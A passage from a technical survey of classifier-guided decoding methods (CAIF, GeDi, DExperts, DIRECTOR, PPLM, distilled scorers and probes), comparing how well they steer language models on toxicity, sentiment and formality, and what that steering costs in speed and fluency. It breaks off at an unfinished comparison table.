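In their main test, Sitdikov and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web text. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt with GPT-2 Large, using Toxic-bert to guide decoding with α = −5. They then evaluated the results with a different classifier, a RoBERTa model trained to detect offensive tweets.

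| Method | Sampling | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-2 | top-p, 0.9 | 43.1% | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | top-p, 0.9 | 40.0% | 17.7 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | top-p, 0.9 | 11.2% | 13.7 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | top-p, 0.9 | 7.5% | 13.9 | 32.4 |
| DExperts | top-k, 20 | 6.4% | 13.3 | 20.2 |
| CAIF | top-k, 20 | 3.3% | 12.0 | 15.0 |

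The drop from 43.1% to 3.3% is good evidence that a whole-text classifier can steer a generator despite its weakness on fragments. The average toxicity score fell by only a third because most continuations were harmless to begin with.

The perplexities are harder to compare. CAIF's is lower than unguided GPT-2's, but probably because of top-k sampling rather than guidance. Sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens (*k* = 20) lowered the perplexity of DExperts from 32.4 to 20.2, which accounts for about 70% of the original gap between DExperts and CAIF. The table has no unguided GPT-2 with the same sampling, but Troshin and colleagues measured 11.7 for GPT-2 Large with *k* = 20 and very light guidance. So CAIF probably raised perplexity by a few points. It also reduced variety slightly, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 85% to 81%.

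Some of CAIF's strongly guided samples make little sense, although toxic-bert may well classify them as harmless. From the prompt "Her death was first", unguided GPT-2 wrote about a strangling. At α = −5, it mentioned a news report in one continuation and then wrote that "the coroner confirmed that she survived". At α = −10, it wrote that her death was "celebrated widely" for her achievements in science. The samples come from the smallest GPT-2, which often contradicted itself even without guidance.

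### The cost of scoring each candidate

Because BERT can't reuse its work on the prefix, the number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the text's length. A left-to-right classifier can, so it processes only the candidate itself. All-candidates scoring gets the scores for the whole vocabulary from a single pass. The table counts the tokens the guiding model processes for 100 candidates per step, excluding the prompt.

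| Guiding model | 20-token text | 100-token text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one candidate at a time | 21,000 | 505,000 |
| Left-to-right classifier, one candidate at a time | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| All-candidates scoring | 20 | 100 |

Actual running times differ less, because a graphics processor can handle 100 short texts in parallel. Sitdikov and colleagues found that, on one such processor, CAIF was faster than GeDi and DExperts for texts of up to 20 tokens, comparable for texts of up to 50, and slower for longer texts.

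The classifier also needs much less computation relative to the generator when the generator is as large as today's models. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Scoring 100 candidates after a 50-token prefix with a 110-million-parameter BERT then takes about 700 times as much computation as one step of GPT-2 Large, but only about 8 times as much as one step of a 72-billion-parameter model. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch used ModernBERT to steer a generator of that size towards simple Japanese.

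*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, still gives per-candidate scoring as the main reason token-level guidance is slow. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* measures the slowdown with a newer generator, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Generating 100 summaries took 2 minutes without guidance, 29 to 32 minutes with per-candidate scoring of only 10 candidates per step, and 5 minutes with all-candidates scoring. The reward models were as large as the generator, so a small classifier would add less time.

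### Guiding only some of the steps

Running the classifier at only some steps reduces computation. The simplest rule is to run it at regular intervals. With a period of 5, CAIF guides every fifth token and the generator produces the other four without guidance. The generator may, however, generate a toxic word at an unguided step.

A better rule is to guide the steps where the generator is undecided. Entropy measures how undecided it is:

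$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. It is low after "He flew to New", where the next token is probably "York", and high after "The film was", where many words are reasonable. The program calculates *H* from probabilities it already has, and runs the classifier only if *H* is above a threshold.

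In Sitdikov and colleagues' tests, an entropy threshold of 3.2 led to guiding about half the steps, and a threshold of 5.0 about a fifth. For toxicity, the entropy rule did marginally better than a periodic rule that guided the same share of steps, and only slightly worse than guiding every step. For sentiment, guiding half the steps worked as well as guiding every step after neutral prompts and better after negative ones, although it sometimes needed a larger α.

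Skipping the classifier at predictable steps usually does little harm, because when one token has nearly all the probability, moderate guidance rarely changes the choice and stronger guidance may break a fixed phrase. But skipping can miss rare, serious errors. If a slur consists of two tokens, the second is highly predictable once the generator has written the first, so the program would skip the classifier just when the word becomes recognisable.

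Dekoninck and colleagues adapt speculative sampling to save computation without changing the probabilities. A faster model drafts several tokens, and a slower one checks them all in a single pass. If a token fails the check, the program draws a replacement and discards everything after it. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text follows the same distribution as if the slower model had run at every step. For combinations of several models, this cut the number of model calls by up to 64%.

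### Distilling the classifier

A developer can also train a fast model, the student, to imitate a slow classifier, the teacher. This is called distillation. Troshin and colleagues' teacher was Deng and Raffel's RAD, which scores one candidate at a time. Their student reads the prefix once and produces a hidden state $h$. Every token *v* in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $e(v)$, and the student's score for it is

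$$r(v \mid x_{<i}) = h \cdot w + h \cdot W e(v)$$

The student's score for a token $v$ has two terms. The first scores the prefix, and the second estimates how much adding $v$ would change that score. Multiplying $h$ by a single large matrix gives the scores for all tokens at once. Training adjusts the vector $w$, the matrix $W$ and most of the student network to match the teacher's scores on the training texts. An extra penalty keeps the second term near zero for random tokens, so the student has little effect on the generator where it has learned nothing.

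Troshin and colleagues found that the student nearly matched the teacher on the average toxicity score of each prompt's worst continuation, but did less well on the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. With GPT-2 Large, both models could reduce this share to 0.5%, but the student's perplexity at that point was 15.8, compared with 12.6 for the teacher. The gap was similar with Llama 2. The student did better on sentiment. After negative prompts, it produced positive continuations 55% of the time at a perplexity of 20, compared with 53% at a perplexity of 28 for the teacher.

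All-candidates scoring is limited because the student has to compress everything relevant about the prefix into $h$, which has only 768 numbers in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. This is more than enough if each word has roughly the same effect in every context, but the scoring can fail if it depends on exact combinations of words. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows some pairs of first and last names and blocks others. Their toxicity and sentiment data were simple enough to fit within the limit.

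Distillation can also improve the scores themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models*, trained a fast sentiment classifier on GPT-2's hidden states, once directly on film-review labels and once with a slower classifier as its teacher. The directly trained version was more accurate on test reviews (92.8% compared with 89.2%) but worse at steering. With it, 91% of the generated texts had the intended sentiment, at a perplexity of 45, compared with 99% at a perplexity of 19 for the distilled version. The directly trained version's scores jumped between extremes from word to word. In "The food is awful but the service is nice", its probability of positive sentiment was 0.967 after "is", zero after "awful" and 0.744 after the second "the". The distilled version's probability stayed between 0.17 and 0.58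 throughout the sentence.

The training target also matters. FaRMA, the fast scorer in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, predicts the reward of a prefix's best possible completion instead of the average. Suppose one prefix leads equally often to texts with rewards of 6 and −6, and another always leads to 4. An average-based scorer rates the second prefix higher, while FaRMA rates the first higher. The paper argues that the average depends too much on how the generator already tends to behave, which guidance is supposed to change. This is fair if later steps can reliably steer away from the bad completion. If they can't, the average is safer, especially for toxicity.

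### GeDi

GeDi gets scores for all candidates by replacing BERT with a small language model. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on labelled texts with the label placed at the start of each text. The model can then predict the next token of a positive text or of a negative one, depending on the label it receives. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classifier:

$$p(a \mid x_{\le i}) = \frac{p(a) \prod_{j \le i} p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a)}{p(a) \prod_{j \le i} p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a) + p(\bar a) \prod_{j \le i} p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, \bar a)}$$

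Here $\bar a$ stands for the opposite attribute. The program has already computed the factors for earlier tokens, so each step takes two passes, one per label, however large the vocabulary is. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The painting". The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and the negative model gives it 0.01, so its score is 0.1/0.11 = 0.91. For "of", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, and the score is 0.38.

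Comparing the two predictions also cancels what the two classes share. A model trained on film reviews assigns high probability to words like "cinematic" under both labels, so these words gain no advantage. Krause and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate continuations of book passages. When the review-trained model wrote positive continuations itself, raters thought 61% of them resembled film reviews. When it guided GPT-2 XL instead, they thought only 2% did. Guidance increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, while PPLM took 3.1 seconds.

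This speed requires a more specialised guide. The guide has to use the same tokens as the generator, so a developer can't download one for any model. In 2022, Sitdikov and colleagues found about 10,000 text classifiers on Hugging Face, but a search for topic-conditioned language models returned only 23. Language models also tend to be worse classifiers than networks trained to classify, so Krause and colleagues added a classification loss during training.

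The evidence on GeDi's fluency is mixed. In Krause and colleagues' test, people rated its detoxified texts slightly higher for quality than unguided GPT-2's (3.44 compared with 3.23 out of 4). However, Zhong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 170 when they used GeDi to control sentiment, and their raters gave it 2.6 out of 5 for fluency. They attribute this to GeDi scoring attribute words too far above ordinary words. In their example, "good" scores 2.4 times as high as "of", and 84 times as high at α = 5, even though "The painting good" is ungrammatical. Their own method, Air-Decoding, replaces each probability *p* from the two models with −1/ln *p* before comparing them, which reduces the ratio to 1.45. It reached a perplexity of 27 and a fluency rating of 4.0, with slightly better control of sentiment.

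### DExperts

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, doesn't calculate a class probability at all. It uses two language models, an expert fine-tuned on text with the attribute and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text without it. The program multiplies the generator's probability by the ratio of their predictions:

$$\tilde p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \left( \frac{p^{+}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p^{-}(x_i \mid x_{<i})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

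DExperts' ratio depends only on the candidate token, while GeDi's score depends on the whole text so far. Suppose one candidate is 10 times as likely in positive text as in negative text, and another is equally likely in both. After a neutral prefix, the GeDi formula scores them at 0.91 and 0.50, favouring the first by a factor of 1.8. If the prefix already has a 99% probability of being positive, the scores are 0.999 and 0.990, so the formula barely favours the first. In practice, GeDi weakens this effect by averaging over the text's length. DExperts favours the first candidate by a factor of 10 in both cases, so it keeps adding positive words to text that is already positive.

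Bayes' rule also connects DExperts to CAIF. If DExperts' two models perfectly described the generator's own harmless and toxic texts, the ratio of the harmless model's probability to the toxic model's would be proportional to $(1-p)/p$, where *p* is the probability of toxicity. This is the product of CAIF's two avoidance formulas, so DExperts would distinguish between candidates at both low and high toxicity. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used for toxicity, it would favour a candidate scored 0.01 over one scored 0.02 by a factor of 4, and 0.95 over 0.99 by a factor of 27. This may be why DExperts did better than CAIF on the most toxic prompts.

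In Liu and colleagues' test on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%, as scored by the Perspective API. The effect was smaller in the human evaluation, where people judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. A small difference is unsurprising there, because most single continuations of harmless prompts would not have been toxic anyway. With small experts, DExperts took 0.19 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.09 for GPT-2 alone and 0.28 for GeDi.

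DExperts needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning to match GeDi on toxicity. Because GPT-3 used GPT-2's vocabulary, DExperts could also steer it through an interface that returned only the 100 most probable tokens. With only an anti-expert trained on negative reviews, DExperts turned 4% of negative prompts positive, compared with 36% when it used both experts. Zhong and colleagues left DExperts out of their topic test because they considered it unsuitable for more than two classes, although Liu and colleagues note that their formula can include additional experts.

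Liu and colleagues argue that language models steer better when combined directly than when converted into a classifier. Their results against GeDi support this, but they did not test an ordinary classifier. CAIF beat DExperts even when both used top-k sampling, but Sitdikov and colleagues compared only one strength setting for each. Troshin and colleagues varied the strength of both DExperts and their distilled scorer on 1,000 prompts, and the scorer achieved lower toxicity at the same perplexity. They attribute this to training the scorer to predict toxicity itself, whereas the expert models in DExperts were trained to predict the next word of toxic and harmless comments.

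## Sharing hidden states between generator and classifier

A separate BERT classifier repeats work, because the generator has already computed a hidden state for every token in the prefix. Reusing these states would avoid most of the computation that guidance adds, but a developer can't pass them directly to BERT.

GPT-2 and BERT split text into different tokens, so their hidden states don't match one to one. The numbers in those states also mean different things, because each model starts training from its own random weights. Nothing ties the 200th number in a GPT-2 vector to the 200th number in a BERT vector, and the vectors may not even have the same length. BERT's layers are also trained on states that include context from both sides of each word, while a generator's hidden states only include context from earlier words.

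A shared design needs a classifier trained on the generator's own states, preferably on unfinished texts, as in FUDGE. It also needs a way to distinguish between candidate next words, because the hidden state at the end of "The film was" is the same whether the next word is "superb" or "dull". The program could run the generator once per candidate and classify the resulting states, but with a large generator this would take more computation than running a separate BERT classifier. Most shared designs avoid these extra runs, either by scoring every candidate from the single existing state or by changing the states themselves.

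### Two output layers on one network

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) adds a second output layer to a language model. The usual layer, the language-model head, multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and applies a softmax. The classifier head multiplies the same hidden state by another matrix of the same size, but turns each result into a separate probability. For example, the value for "dull" is the predicted probability that the text will have the attribute if "dull" comes next. One step of the generator therefore produces both factors of the guidance rule for the whole vocabulary.

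Training minimises a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is the negative log-probability of the next token in unlabelled text. The second is the cross-entropy of the classifier head on labelled text, weighted by λ. Training alternates between batches of unlabelled and labelled text, and both losses update the shared network. λ can differ from the guidance strength α, and in the best version for safety, λ was 0.2 and α was 5.

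Each position in a labelled text has only one next token, so only one of the classifier head's many outputs gets a label there. The others can drift to arbitrary values, but the program uses them all during decoding. Arora and colleagues tested an extra penalty that pulls the unlabelled outputs towards 0.5, so that tokens with no training evidence all get the same neutral score.

Their main test used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters that tended to respond abusively to abusive messages. They gave it toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts, and a safety classifier judged the replies. To check for damage to ordinary conversation, they also measured how many words its replies to harmless prompts shared with reference replies.

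| Method | Replies judged safe | Word overlap (F1) in ordinary conversation | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.228 |
| Reranking finished drafts | 0.746 | 0.153 | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.154 | 1.988 |
| DIRECTOR, core frozen | 0.775 | 0.157 | 0.523 |
| DIRECTOR, trained jointly | 0.903 | 0.156 | 0.316 |
| DIRECTOR, trained jointly, with the extra penalty | 0.933 | 0.158 | 0.286 |

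DIRECTOR was about six times as fast as FUDGE, which ran a separate 300-million-parameter classifier on 10 candidates at every step. The frozen version's time of 0.523 seconds is odd, since its network has the same size and shape as DIRECTOR's. Longer replies may explain it, because the times are per example, not per token.

The safety scores are not fully independent, because the classifier that scored the replies was trained on the same safety datasets as DIRECTOR's classifier head and may share its errors. The scoring classifier also selected the drafts in the reranking test, which should have favoured reranking, yet DIRECTOR still did much better. Human ratings support the improvement but suggest that the classifier's safety scores are too high. Of 150 replies from each model, people considered 107 of DIRECTOR's safe (71%) and 54 of the unguided model's (36%). They preferred DIRECTOR's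 reply 67 times and the unguided model's 17 times, with 66 ties. Some of the safe replies were rather generic, such as an apology for hurt feelings in answer to a string of insults.

### What freezing the core costs

In the frozen version, Arora and colleagues first trained the language model, then froze it and trained only the classifier head. Joint training can change all of the generator's weights, so setting α = 0 no longer restores the original model. The language-model head's perplexity also rose slightly in some experiments.

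Arora and colleagues' results with a frozen core are more mixed than their conclusion that freezing doesn't work well. On safety, the frozen version closed less than two-thirds of the gap between the unguided model and the jointly trained one. In a second task, which penalised replies that contradict the earlier conversation, the judging classifier accepted 77.0% of unguided replies, 88.0% with FUDGE, 91.4% with a frozen core and 92.1% with joint training. In a third task, the frozen version cut a repetition score from 74.8 to 34.3, while the jointly trained version with the same type of labels cut it to 22.9. So a frozen core can be nearly as good as joint training, depending on whether its hidden states already make the attribute easy to detect.

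A bigger classifier head might recover some of the loss. In preliminary experiments, Arora and colleagues gave the head extra layers of its own, which improved its accuracy but used more memory and took some extra time.

### The limit on scoring every candidate at once

Low-rank RAD, the fast scorer that Troshin and colleagues distilled from RAD, has an output layer similar to DIRECTOR's classifier head. It is a separate small model that has to use the generator's tokens but doesn't use its hidden states. The limit that Troshin and colleagues identified still applies, as it does whenever all the scores come from multiplying one hidden state by a matrix. DIRECTOR's head also does this, before converting the results to probabilities.

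Imagine a huge table of correct scores, with one row per prefix and one column per vocabulary token. If the hidden state contains *d* numbers, the model has *d* numbers for each prefix and *d* for each token, and a score is the sum of their products. The table of scores it can produce is therefore

$$\hat R = HA, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(\hat R) \le d$$

where $H$ holds the hidden states and $A$ the token vectors. The rank of a table is the smallest number of basic rows from which all its rows can be built by scaling and adding. If the correct table has a higher rank than *d*, the model can't reproduce it, however good its hidden states are.

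A tiny example shows why. Suppose these are the correct scores for positive sentiment:

| Prefix | "bad" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| The film was not | 1 | 0 |
| The film was very | 0 | 1 |

With *d* = 1, each prefix and each token has one number, and the score is the product of the two. "Bad" should score 1 after "not", so the number for "not" can't be zero. "Good" should score 0 after "not", so the number for "good" must be zero. But then "good" also scores 0 after "very", where it should score 1. With *d* = 2, all three scores can be correct.

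With *d* = 768, as in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, a great many such patterns fit within the limit. To exceed it, Troshin and colleagues turned their example of allowed and blocked names into a test. They took 1,024 first names and 1,024 last names, allowed each first name with one matching last name, blocked about half of the other pairs and left the rest unlabelled. They arranged the pairs so that the table has rank 1,024 however the missing scores are filled in. The original RAD, which reads each candidate as part of the text, learned the rule almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.000005. Low-rank RAD's error did not fall below 0.0001.

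The toxicity and sentiment training data fitted within the limit largely because most prefixes occur only once. Such a prefix has one known score, so the model can match it by giving every token that score. Together, these rows need a rank of only 1. Prefixes with several known continuations are harder to fit, and Troshin and colleagues fitted them with tables of various ranks. With a total rank of 256, the mean squared error was 0.00003 for toxicity and 0.0003 for sentiment. With a total rank of 768, it was below 0.000001 for both.

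This is weaker evidence than the tiny errors suggest, because sparse data is easy to fit. The rank limit doesn't prevent the model from learning the training labels, but people's judgements of the missing combinations might still need a higher rank. Troshin and colleagues also used the original RAD to score the whole vocabulary after a sample of prefixes. The name experiment had shown that this model can produce high-rank tables, but its scores for toxicity and sentiment had a rank below 768. But it had learned from the same sparse labels, and Troshin and colleagues leave open whether some patterns of toxicity need a higher rank. A developer working with irony or coded insults, where the same word can be harmless or abusive depending on another word, should compare the fast scorer with a per-candidate one on those cases.

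Low-rank RAD's penalty on random tokens serves the same purpose as DIRECTOR's. Removing it made the text slightly less fluent and raised the rank of the scores.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes another design, a small three-layer network that takes a hidden state from inside a frozen language model and the embedding of one candidate token, which is the vector that represents the token in the model. The most probable candidates are scored in a single batch. Because the network combines the two vectors nonlinearly, the size of the hidden state doesn't limit the rank of its score matrix. The paper uses this design to make answers more factual, so whether it works for emotion or style is an open question.

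### Reading more than the last layer

DIRECTOR's frozen version may have done worse on safety because the hidden states lacked the necessary information, or because the classifier head read the wrong ones. Research on probes from 2026 makes the second explanation more plausible. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training a generator to predict the next token doesn't teach it to summarise a sentence in the last token's hidden state. The paper also cites a comparison over 32 tasks in which middle layers often gave better sentence representations than the final layer.

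Meyoyan and Del Corro built probes that combine the hidden states of all tokens and layers of a frozen model. A probe first summarises the tokens within each layer, then combines the layer summaries into one vector and classifies it. The simplest version uses a fixed average or maximum at both stages. The next one learns how much weight to give each token and layer. The largest uses a small attention network. The table shows their results with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

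| Probe | Added weights (toxicity) | Toxicity F1 | Toxicity F1, trained on another dataset | Emotion accuracy | Milliseconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 3,000 | 0.735 | 0.533 | 69.2% | 29.7 |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 0.805 | 0.648 | 84.6% | 30.9 |
| Attention | 35 million | 0.845 | 0.729 | 87.7% | 40.3 |

Llama alone took 26.4 milliseconds to process a prompt and produce one token. Running a separate toxicity classifier with 780 million parameters beforehand raised this to 88.3 milliseconds, and that classifier's F1 was 0.822. The largest probe had a higher F1 and added less than a quarter as much time. Its F1 was similar on two larger models, at 0.862 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.838 for Qwen3-30B.

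Learned weights raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for emotion but only one point for sentiment in film reviews. This suggests that a simple average of hidden states is enough to tell positive from negative, but loses much of the information about specific emotions. On toxic prompts, the learned weights were spread over layers 17 to 28, the final layer. A developer who builds an emotion classifier on a generator should therefore try several layers before concluding that the generator needs retraining.

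How well a probe works still depends on the type of text it was trained on. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained their largest probe on a different safety dataset, its F1 fell from 0.845 to 0.729, and the simplest probe did much worse.

These experiments classify finished prompts and don't steer any text. To guide decoding, a probe would have to learn from prefixes and score each candidate token. The attention version would also have to reprocess the whole text as it grows, while a weighted average would only need an update after each token. The results are good evidence that a frozen generator's states contain the information, but not that a probe can use it to choose the next word well.

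### PPLM and the cached text

PPLM also uses a classifier on the hidden states, but it does so to change the generator's record of the text so far rather than to score candidates. The new record changes the probabilities of all tokens at once.

This record consists of keys and values. In every layer of a transformer, each token has a key, which other tokens use to decide how relevant it is, and a value, which contains the information they take from it. A new token compares itself with all earlier keys and receives a weighted average of the values. The generator stores the keys and values for reuse. They are the only route by which earlier text can influence later tokens, so changing them is a bit like changing how the generator interprets what it has written. To write one token, PPLM goes through these steps:

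1. Run the generator to get its ordinary probabilities for the next token.
2. Estimate the probability that the text will have the attribute. The classifier needs a hidden state for the next token, which doesn't exist yet, so the program feeds the generator an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each stored number would affect the log-probability of the attribute.
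4. Move the stored keys and values a small step in the direction that raises it. Repeat steps 2 to 4 between 3 and 10 times.
5. Run the generator with the changed keys and values, and sample a token from the new probabilities.

If $H$ stands for the stored keys and values and $\Delta H$ for the total change, which starts at zero, each step is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \eta \, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

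The constant η sets the step size, and the denominator keeps very large or very small gradients from dominating. The classifier is a single layer on the average of the hidden states, with about 1,000 weights per attribute, so training it takes very little compute. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used word lists, and the gradient raises the total probability of the listed words. This also made related, unlisted words more likely, which a fixed bonus for the listed words can't do.

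### Keeping the changed text fluent

Following the classifier's gradient can change the hidden states in ways that no real text would. Dathathri and colleagues warn that the method would quickly generate unrealistic text without constraints, so PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and the original next-token probabilities. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The program multiplies it by a small weight (0.01) and subtracts the result from the quantity that the gradient step increases.

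The second safeguard mixes the changed probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original ones just before sampling:

$$p_{\text{final}}(x_i) \;\propto\; \tilde p(x_i)^{g} \; p(x_i)^{1-g}$$

Values of *g* between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Even a small weight on the original probabilities substantially reduces the relative probability of a token that the original generator made very unlikely. For example, if the changed states make a strange token 5 times as likely as a sensible one, but the original generator made it 500 times less likely, then with *g* = 0.9 the strange token is only 2.3 times as likely.

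Dathathri and colleagues then separated the effect of the gradients from that of reranking. In the versions with reranking, the program generated several drafts, discarded repetitive ones and kept the draft that the guiding classifier scored highest. People judged all the results, rating fluency from 1 to 5.

| Version | Correct sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) | On topic | Fluency (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
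| Unguided GPT-2 Medium | 19.3% | 3.54 | 11.1% | 3.60 |
| Reranking only | 41.5% | 3.65 | 15.8% | 3.68 |
| Gradients only | 39.6% | 2.79 | 46.9% | 3.39 |
| Gradients and reranking | 73.7% | 3.29 | 51.7% | 3.52 |

For sentiment, the gradients alone were no better than picking the best of several unsteered drafts, and they made the text much less fluent. The often-quoted 73.7% for sentiment depends on using both gradients and reranking. For topics, the gradients produced most of the improvement. This difference makes sense because GPT-2 often writes a clearly positive or negative draft by chance but rarely writes about a given topic without steering, so reranking has few on-topic drafts to choose from.

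Fluency fell even with both safeguards on, and perplexity did not reflect the drop. With gradients only, perplexity in the sentiment test was 41.8, slightly better than the unguided model's 42.1, but the human fluency rating fell by 0.75 points. Reranking recovered about two-thirds of the drop, possibly because it removed repetitive drafts.

Dathathri and colleagues also concluded that changing the hidden states is more effective than reweighting the output probabilities. In their comparison, people judged PPLM's text to be on topic 47.8% of the time, against 35.7% for text generated by direct reweighting. But this was a weak version of reweighting, and FUDGE later beat PPLM clearly on topic control, so access to the hidden states was evidently less important than a good forecast.

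PPLM was better at reducing toxicity in extreme cases. With adversarial prompts optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text, PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share was 8% to 12% without guidance and 4% to 10% with it, a much less convincing difference.

### The same idea in translation

Translation makes it easier to check whether guidance preserves meaning, because there is a source text and a reference translation. *How Transferable are Attribute Controllers on Pretrained Multilingual Translation Models?* (Liu and Niehues, 2023) applies PPLM's method to the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a model that translates between 200 languages. The classifier predicts formality or grammatical gender from the average of the final layer's hidden states, and its gradients change the stored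 keys and values. A classifier that used single tokens instead of the average was much less accurate (66.1% compared with 86.7% for German formality).

They compared guidance to fine-tuning a separate copy of the translation model for each attribute. Both methods used 400 example sentences per language and level of formality. The table shows how often translations from English had the requested formality.

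| Request | Unguided | Gradient guidance | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, formal | 45.6% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| German, informal | 54.4% | 89.6% | 100.0% |
| Hindi, informal | 3.3% | 30.7% | 99.2% |
| Italian, formal | 3.2% | 18.7% | 98.6% |

Guidance worked well where the model already produced both forms but failed where it almost always chose one. Fine-tuning didn't have this problem. A small change to the stored states can shift a balanced choice, but it can't easily make the generator use a form it almost never chooses. With a frozen generator, it therefore makes sense to check how often the attribute occurs without guidance before building anything.

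Guidance compared better with fine-tuning when the training data didn't match the task. Liu and Niehues trained controllers on other languages and then asked for formal or informal Korean. Averaged over the two requests, guidance reached 64% to 66%, compared with 56% to 61% for fine-tuning. For grammatical gender, they trained on artificial Spanish sentences of at most seven words and tested on transcribed talks. Guidance raised accuracy on feminine forms from 58.8% to 75.0% with no significant loss of translation quality. Fine-tuning reached 90.2% but lowered the quality score from 84.9 to 84.0.

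Combining guidance with fine-tuning gave the most accurate control. For Portuguese, a language without training examples, average formality accuracy was 82.4% with guidance, 75.3% with fine-tuning and 91.6% with both. The main drawback was speed, because every token requires several gradient steps through the translation model. Liu and Niehues consider further speed-ups necessary for realistic deployment.

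### When the classifier is satisfied and the text is not

*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, August 2026) shows what happens without safeguards like PPLM's in a related design called a concept bottleneck. In such a model, all information about the attributes passes through a short internal code. During training, an encoder turns a text into this code, using 32 numbers for each attribute. Small classifier heads learn to predict the attributes from the code, and an injector uses it to change the hidden states in every layer of the generator. The generator, lightly tuned with LoRA, learns to reproduce the original text.

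When a user asks for a new text, the encoder has nothing to read, so the program needs another way to get a code. An obvious way is to start with some code and adjust it until the classifier heads predict the requested attributes. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion. They tested it on restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Cuisine has five options and the others have two, so random guessing would be right 42.5% of the time on average.

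After 50 optimisation steps, the heads gave the requested attributes a high probability. But across four generators with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the generated texts had the right attributes only 41% to 47% of the time. Much of the output was unusable. One text only repeated the words "class", "kids" and "special", and others were grammatical but had nothing to do with restaurants. A language model judging a sample of 20 texts found no fluent review.

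The heads' scores can keep rising far outside the range of codes that the generator was trained on. In an invented example with a one-number code, suppose the codes of real reviews lie between −1 and 1, and the head computes the probability of positive sentiment from the logit 2*z*. The probability is 0.88 at *z* = 1 and 0.99995 at *z* = 5, so the optimiser moves towards 5, although the generator was never trained on such a code. Bing and Shao found that optimised codes lay 3.3 to 3.7 from the centre of the training codes, on a scale where the codes of real reviews lay about 1.0 from it. In Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, these optimised codes changed the hidden states about 40 times as much as the code of a real review did.

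If distance from the training codes is the problem, a penalty on it should help. Bing and Shao added one to the objective:

$$\text{cross-entropy of the heads} \;+\; \beta \; \operatorname{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each number in the training codes, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The paper also tests a method that avoids optimisation by training a small network to predict the average code for any combination of attributes. The table shows average accuracy on combinations that occurred in training.

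| How the program gets the code | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise against the heads | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Optimise with the penalty | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Predict the average code | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The penalty raised accuracy well above chance on both generators and lowered GPT-2's perplexity from about 130 to about 20. A second penalty, which applies only when a number is more than two standard deviations from the average, also raised accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, so the improvement probably did not come only from pulling every code towards the middle. Predicting the average code worked even better. Each real review's code also contains details of that particular review, which averaging removes.

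These results don't refute PPLM, because Bing and Shao removed the kind of protection that PPLM has. PPLM starts from the stored states of a real text, takes a few steps, and uses the original generator's probabilities both in its objective and when it samples. Bing and Shao limit their claim to concept-bottleneck models, and argue that regularisation (such as these penalties) helps methods like PPLM avoid the same failure. PPLM may still have a mild form of it, which would explain why gradients alone made its text less fluent.

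The study also quotes results from an earlier benchmark with the same four attributes, in which PPLM scored 42.5% and FUDGE 41.7%, both at chance level, on a combination missing from the training data. FUDGE doesn't change any hidden states, so states outside the training distribution can't explain its failure, and they may not explain PPLM's either. PPLM's good results with one attribute are therefore not evidence that it can control four at once.

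### Choosing a design

The table includes the separate BERT classifier for comparison. Developers can access a generator's hidden states only if the model has open weights or they work at the company that runs it. Those with access should probably start with a frozen generator and a probe trained on prefixes, and consider joint training only if the probe can't detect the attribute.

| Design | Access to the generator | What has to be trained | Cost while writing | Main weakness |
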